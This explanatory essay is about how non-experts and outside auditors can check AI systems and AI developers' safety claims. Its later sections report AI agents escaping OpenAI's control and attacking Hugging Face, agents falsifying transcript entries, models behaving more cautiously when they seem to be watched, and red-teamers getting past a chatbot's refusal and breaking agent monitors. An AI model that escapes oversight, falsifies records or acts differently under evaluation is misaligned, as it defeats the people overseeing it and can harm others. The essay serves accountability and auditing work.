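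A few months later Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to newer models working as agents, which carry out the steps themselves instead of advising a person. The agents solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total, with instructions that contained no real security knowledge. Because the models had also improved, the comparison can't show how much the human users had held the chatbots back. But it does mean that a study of novices using last year's AI may badly underestimate what novices can do now.

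In a hacking competition, by contrast, experienced teams gained a lot from AI, while less skilled teams did worse with it, according to IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026). AI agents were used by 120 teams and not by the other 958. This wasn't a randomised trial, so the weaker teams that used AI may have differed in other ways from those that didn't.

A novice might also use AI to become a better reviewer. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) tested something similar with tutoring. It reports that novices no longer performed significantly worse than experts after receiving the experts' unspoken know-how, which an AI model had put into words. The experts' own explanations of what they knew had a similar effect, and only one of three AI versions did better.

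But people can also use AI to skip the learning. *Skill or Shortcut* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) examined six years of data from Carnegie Mellon University's security competitions for students. It found a 43-point gap in improvement rates between students who competed before and after AI tools arrived, and concluded that people can now get right answers without building the skill. That may not matter to a treasurer who needs one answer, but she will be no better at judging later answers.

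### Checking the AI reviewer

Suppose the treasurer asks an AI model to examine the payment firm's code. She has to decide whether its findings are right and whether it has checked everything it should. She also has to decide whether it is honest, especially if the firm supplied the model or wrote its instructions. She can't settle any of this by reading the code, so step 3 of the argument against non-expert review seems to apply to the AI model as it did to a human expert.

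She can avoid part of the problem by asking for a demonstration, since anyone can watch an attack succeed. Stenberg asks for one with every report, and notes that AI models can now often produce one after a prompt or two. Requiring a demonstration on an untampered copy of the program would have exposed the invented crash. It wouldn't have shown that three of the Mythos findings were documented behaviour, and it can't check a model's report that it found no flaws.

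Non-experts can also compare several AI systems from different companies. These systems are less likely to all share a hidden loyalty to the payment firm, but they can still make the same mistakes. On one physics problem in *TheoPhysEval*, three models from different companies, without web search, all calculated lengths where the problem called for areas.

A majority vote can also be worse than the best single model. With web search, Astra solved 49 problems and the other four models solved 46, 34, 27 and 21, but none of them solved the one that Astra missed. A majority vote of all five therefore could not have solved more problems than Astra alone, and would have done worse wherever the weaker models outvoted it. The treasurer would do better to pay an expert to look at the points where the models disagree, much as the physicists rechecked their solutions when Astra gave unexpected answers.

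She could also measure how often the AI model finds planted flaws. An AI model can examine hundreds of practice systems without fatigue or consultant's fees, so its detection rate is easier to measure than a person's. But she has to count false alarms too. Suppose half of all payment systems have a serious flaw, and she compares two rules for what counts as a warning. The rates are illustrative.

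| What counts as a warning | Flawed systems that get one | Sound systems that get one | Chance of a flaw after a warning | Chance of a flaw after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything the model calls serious | 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Only flaws it can demonstrate | 70% | 5% | 93% | 24% |

Under the first rule, a warning barely changes what she should believe, because most sound systems also get a warning. Asking for a demonstration makes a warning much more informative and makes a clean report only slightly less informative.

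The rates have to be measured on the model she is using, and measured again for each new version. They are also a poor guide to how well the model finds unfamiliar kinds of flaw. Stenberg wrote in May that AI tools had found many new examples of known kinds of error in curl but no new kind. AI tools can also miss familiar kinds. The Mythos scan that month found no flaws in how curl manages memory, but in September an Anthropic researcher using the company's scanner reported one that Stenberg called among curl's worst in a long time. If that flaw was already in the code in May, the earlier scan missed it. A measured detection rate is a guide to an AI model's honesty only if the model behaves the same way in the test as in the real review.

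### When the explanation is convincing

The treasurer might instead ask the AI model to explain its verdict and see whether she finds the explanation convincing. Research on persuasion suggests this is a bad test. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, people rated their agreement with a political proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with a person or an AI model that was trying to persuade them. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, among them four world champions, who had chosen the topics and prepared for them.

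On average, the debaters moved people's ratings by 8.3 points more than a conversation about something else did, and the AI models moved them by another 4.6 points. Later, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them, but it still did better. The AI's advantage disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person.

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the advantage to the number of claims the AI made. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when they restricted it. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners hardly noticed falsehoods. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of the persuader's claims that were false. False claims were as strongly associated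 as true ones with listeners feeling they had learned a lot.

The listeners discussed political opinions for a median of 14 minutes, and nobody had asked them to check facts. A reviewer with a week and access to documents should be harder to fool. Delay may also help, since the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 by the time the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. But AI models can produce any number of explanations that sound thorough and well informed, whether or not they are right, so a reviewer who relies on that impression could still be misled.

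The treasurer can ask the model for the two or three claims its verdict depends on, and spend her time checking those. Stenberg gives similar advice to people who report flaws in curl. AI-written reports often run to hundreds of lines, so he wants them to begin with a short paragraph, written by a person, that says what the problem is and what harm it could do. He argues that anyone who can't write that paragraph doesn't yet understand the flaw well enough to report it.

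## Outside review of AI developers' claims

The company that built the treasurer's AI model also makes claims about it, such as that it won't help anyone make a weapon and won't exceed its instructions. The treasurer can measure how well the model finds flaws in payment systems, but she has no practical way to test these claims. Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom campaigns for independent checks on AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that a few dozen organisations worldwide try to. Brundage and colleagues found that in late 2025 most outside evaluators had no more access to the models than ordinary users. A small number now get much more access.

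### Who the reviewers are

One of the most prominent outside reviewers is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI systems. Its website lists 25 technical staff. Donations provide most of its funding. It accepts none from AI companies or from employees of the leading ones, but it uses the companies' models free of charge. In August 2026, METR announced that it had secured about $71 million in funding commitments in six months.

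Apollo Research specialises in studying scheming, in which AI systems covertly pursue goals their developers didn't intend (Apollo Research, 2026). It ran evaluations for all the major AI companies in 2025. In January 2026 it became a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a stated mission as well as profit, and took money from venture investors. Philanthropic donors still fund part of its research. Apollo is also developing software to monitor AI agents, which it aims to sell first to companies at the forefront of building or using them. It therefore hopes to sell to some of the companies whose models it assesses. As a safeguard, it has reserved board seats for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and are allowed to put the mission first.

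The UK's AI Security Institute is a government body with more than 100 technical staff. Its chief technology officer used to lead a team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist is Geoffrey Irving, who, with Christiano and Amodei, proposed AI debate. A reporter who visited in May watched four of its experts try to get a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). When the chatbot refused, they used their own algorithm.

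Commercial firms have also become outside reviewers. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Accenture is also a business partner that promotes Anthropic's products to companies, and NPR found no mention of this potential conflict of interest in either firm's press release. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to check the main findings of OpenAI's own investigation into a July 2026 incident.

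Even well-qualified reviewers often have little time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI to spend five working days examining the Astra model before its release. It got four and cut back its assessment. The voluntary standard that SecureBio follows says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

### A proposal for graded audits

Brundage and colleagues want to replace such improvised arrangements with "frontier AI auditing". Auditors would use extensive non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and to compare its systems and practices with relevant standards. They use "frontier" to mean general-purpose systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best.

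The proposal is to audit the whole company, because a correct finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. An auditor might approve a public chatbot while the company's staff use a version with far wider permissions. A later change to a filter could make the finding outdated even if the model stays the same. A model that refuses dangerous requests in conversation might still do harm as part of a program that takes many steps on its own. And a secure public product offers little protection if a thief can copy the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and run the model without any safeguards.

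Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, which tell readers how far they can rely on an audit.

| Level | Duration | What auditors see | What they could detect | What could escape them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, and some internal documents about it | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in the documents | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
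| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, logs and decision records; interviews across departments | Negligence; selective reporting of good results | Problems in areas they didn't sample; long-running concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Years | Everything, including weights and training data, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself or with hardware |
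| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading inspection |

An AAL-1 auditor mostly takes the company's word for how it works. At AAL-2, auditors rerun some of the company's tests, check that the model they examined is the one customers get, and base their conclusions mainly on direct evidence. They still assume the company isn't actively deceiving them. At AAL-4, auditors no longer make that assumption, and Brundage and colleagues compare an audit at this level to verifying an arms-control treaty.

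They recommend that every frontier developer start with AAL-1 and the most advanced companies soon move up to AAL-2. Their very rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. These are small sums for a leading AI company, and most of the obstacles they name are not about cost: audits could turn into box-ticking, there are too few auditors, companies have weak incentives to take part, and nobody yet has the technology for AAL-3 or AAL-4. Their remedies include accrediting auditors, setting up a body to audit the auditors, and making audits a condition of government contracts.

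Most of the auditors would be private, under public supervision, because governments struggle to hire specialists and keep up with the technology. The AI Security Institute is a partial counterexample, with at least four times as many technical staff as METR lists. Several of the proposal's authors work for METR, Apollo and other organisations that could get more work if governments adopted it. The levels are still useful because a customer can ask which level any published review reached, though it will usually be AAL-1 at best.

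*Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes practice among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers. Outsiders can confirm a developer's tests, try different methods, or supply expertise and staff that the developer lacks. The Forum stresses that this work complements rather than replaces internal safety processes, that few organisations can do it rigorously and securely, and that fully repeating a company's tests may be too expensive or reveal trade secrets.

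Brundage and colleagues would agree with much of that. Their main disagreement with the Forum's report is over who decides how an assessment is run. In the report, developers bring in assessors "where appropriate" and choose the timing and depth they expect to be most informative. Under Brundage and colleagues' proposal, auditors could choose their own criteria and widen the scope if something worried them, and they would hold it against a company if it refused access without a good reason.

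### A review of an Anthropic risk report

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models. Brundage and colleagues count an early review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), among the first AAL-1 audits. A later one, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), shows unusually clearly what such a review can do.

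Anthropic had claimed that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating scientific research was very low. The worry is that an AI system able to do research without people could very quickly advance AI or a dangerous field such as biological weapons. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 couldn't easily replace even an entry-level researcher at the company, and that automation of AI research would give good early warning of automation in other fields. The model had reached the top of the scale on most of Anthropic's automated tests, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

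METR's reviewers saw the survey questions, an internal review of the report, some results of Anthropic's monitoring for signs of faster AI research, and details of what happened after the survey. They found several faults:

- The lowest answer an employee could give to the most important question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". All 16 could have thought there was a 40% chance that the model would soon be able to replace a junior researcher, and the survey would have recorded unanimous doubt.
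- Five employees at first gave answers implying a higher chance. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, but METR describes no similar check on the other eleven, who might have misread the question in the opposite direction.
- The survey opened by telling employees that Anthropic would use it to help decide whether the model had reached a risk threshold. The key table referred to abilities "we don't expect to see".
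- Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. In fact one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) classed this as a significant issue in its original review.

Someone who knew how to design a survey could have raised most of these objections without knowing anything about AI. Other criticisms drew on METR's experience. Its earlier trials with programmers had made it doubt that people can judge how much AI affects their own work. It also pointed out that AI could speed up research enormously before automating it fully, for instance by running every experiment while people chose the direction.

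METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate but agreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It relied on its own tests of the model, and on the fact that the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. A reviewer working before release could not have had the evidence from public use.

METR also acknowledged the limits of its review. It lacked the expertise in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to investigate whether AI research would give early warning of danger in those fields. It had seen only summaries of Anthropic's follow-up conversations, so it had to rely on Anthropic's account of them, though it had no reason to think that anyone had put strong pressure on the five employees. It didn't assess whether Anthropic was right to keep some of the evidence private.

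The review began on March 6 and METR published it on May 8. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication. It didn't block the review or remove anything from it, but in future METR wants companies to have the right only to redact. Readers who see only published reviews can't tell whether a company has blocked a less favorable one unless the reviewer was free to reveal that it existed. Anthropic allowed METR to reveal that this review existed.

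### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped its control and attacked the AI company Hugging Face (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI let two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, study what the agents had done and why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the three reviewers worked. METR took no fee, though its team used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

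OpenAI planned a two-day visit and provided about 285 transcripts it had selected. When the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and provided more transcripts, for a total of about 1,300. To check whether the collection was nearly complete, the investigators randomly picked 100 messages that the agents had sent one another and looked for the transcript each one came from. They estimated that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Accountants similarly check a sample of receipts against a company's books.

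Nobody could read that much material in six days, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. METR couldn't rule out that the agents doing the analysis had lied. At least 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the original agents had falsified, although the ones the investigators found were only small, obvious tests. Like the treasurer, some of the most experienced evaluators in the field were relying on an AI reviewer whose honesty they couldn't confirm.

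OpenAI agreed in advance to seven questions, which did not cover how well its safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended or whether its repairs were adequate. A worried customer would most want to know these things. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, and it limited direct quotes from the agents' reasoning to thirty excerpts. METR acknowledged that its concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stood by its conclusions.

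One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the version posted on the forum LessWrong, thought that OpenAI was taking credit for an independent investigation while imposing extremely restrictive terms. The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board gets after an air crash, required by law if necessary. METR's defence is that OpenAI answered questions openly and handed over far more data than it had first planned. Both points are fair. The investigation is good evidence about how the agents behaved, but it doesn't establish whether OpenAI has fixed the problem.

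### Promises and laws

On September 29, 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House document promising to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the document doesn't specify who qualifies, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the gap is real, because as Desai describes the pledge, a company could meet it with a narrow test lasting a few days.

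In July, Illinois became the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The EU's AI Act encourages large developers to use outside evaluators but doesn't require it, according to NPR. A legal duty would stop companies from skipping review altogether, but it wouldn't by itself give auditors enough time or access, or prevent a company from choosing the most agreeable firm.

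In November OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had introduced safety cases, the kind of structured argument that Britain requires for military aircraft. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff, and another before release. A safety case sets out why the company believes the system is safe, so an outside reviewer can look for the weakest step instead of guessing the argument. But a company can produce one as a formality, as happened with the Nimrod, and outsiders need access to it. Auditors at AAL-2 would read the full version and verify most or all of it.

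### Are the reviewers independent enough?

The experiment with factories in Gujarat suggests that auditors report less honestly when the companies they audit choose and pay them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors at AAL-2 to disclose their terms and avoid depending on a few clients, and at AAL-3 to be paid by someone other than the company they audit. METR refuses payment, but a company unhappy with one review can refuse the next. METR has disclosed that its access to unreleased models gives it a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies. A law that guaranteed access would address this problem better than a change in who pays. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who sits on Apollo's board, argues for such a law because the companies currently "have all the bargaining power".

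Personal ties are harder to regulate. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the July incident is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that he joined the board after the investigation ended. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British safety consultancy, told NPR that anyone with the necessary expertise has probably met people at the companies. If so, a rule against all such ties would exclude many of the best reviewers. Readers can allow for a tie that a reviewer discloses, but they can't tell from the disclosure how much the tie affected the review.

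The sharpest dispute is over evaluators who work inside a company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed this arrangement in September, with access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams and a right to publish. Apollo Research supports the idea and argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught problems like the July incident, which began much earlier in development. Apollo could expect to do some of this work, but its argument doesn't depend on that.

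Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, worries that such evaluators will go to staff drinks on Fridays and become reluctant to criticise their friends. Krywko also quotes the law professor Lilian Edwards, who calls the plan a recipe for "cultural capture", in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Amodei would keep the right to redact sensitive material but promises not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Outsiders cannot check that promise unless the evaluators are free to say that a redaction affected their conclusions, as METR was at OpenAI. Rotating evaluators between companies might also help, though what they had learned about each company would be lost.

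Another objection is that most of the expertise is inside the companies. A White House official made this point to Curi when defending the government's reliance on voluntary measures. Chiodo even says that an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team. Brundage and colleagues propose that a lead auditor bring in specialists as needed, which is more practical but still draws on a small pool. How much this objection matters depends on what the company is claiming.

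### Which claims an outsider can check

Checking whether a company followed its own procedure takes the least technical skill. Suppose a developer says it releases models only after its safety team approves them. A reviewer can compare the dates of approval and release, see which test results the team had when it approved the model, and ask team members privately whether they felt free to refuse. A lawyer or an accountant could do most of this with access to the records and staff. They might miss a forged record or an exception among the releases they didn't check, and even full compliance wouldn't show that the procedure is a good one.

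Reproducing a test result requires engineers who can run the model, though they needn't be able to build one. They also need a nearly identical version of the model, the exact instructions it received and the scoring rules, which the Frontier Model Forum says are often hard to obtain. They must also allow for chance, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of completing each of 100 tasks. The difference between its scores on two runs has a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or about 7 percentage points, so a company could honestly report 43% and the reviewer get 55%. If the company's safety limit is 50%, one repeat isn't enough to tell whether the model exceeds it.

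A reproducible test can still measure the wrong thing. The Forum gives the example of a test of knowledge about germs, which might reflect general microbiology rather than the ability to make a weapon. A reviewer judging this needs expertise in biological weapons more than in AI, and a government specialist may well know more about these weapons than anyone at the company.

Outsiders have been good at refuting security claims, such as the claim that a safeguard resists attack. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October, one employee each from METR and Redwood did the same at OpenAI, with similar results.

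A failed attack is much weaker evidence than a successful one. To vouch for a safeguard, reviewers would have to be at least as good at breaking it as the attackers it will face, though an expert attacker may know little about how to train a model. Reviewers would also need a measurement of how often they find flaws that exist. Without one, a clean report after SecureBio's four days, for example, should change a reader's mind only a little.

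No one can currently establish that a model will behave well in conditions unlike those it was tested in. Reviewers can watch a model in ordinary use, but that only supports claims about similar use. If they check a million randomly chosen conversations and find nothing harmful, the rule of three puts the rate of harmful conversations below about three in a million. A service with 100 million conversations a day could still have up to about 300 harmful ones. This check also doesn't show what the model would do with new tools or among a thousand copies of itself.

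Models may also notice that they are being tested. In August 2026 researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit, gave models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but models tended to be more cautious when the user appeared to work for an AI company. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer did. Chiodo proposes sampling a model's behaviour when it doesn't think it is being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies that this won't reveal new problems before they happen.

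The developers' own experts have this problem too. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" how models behave when they believe nobody is watching. Narrower conclusions are still possible. Alex Mallen of Redwood thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current models don't cheat on tasks in pursuit of some long-term goal, though he also finds it very hard to generalise from test settings. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds and withdraw it automatically when those conditions change. A reviewer who doesn't know how a model works can still reject a company's promise that it will behave well whatever people do with it, because nobody has the evidence to support that claim.
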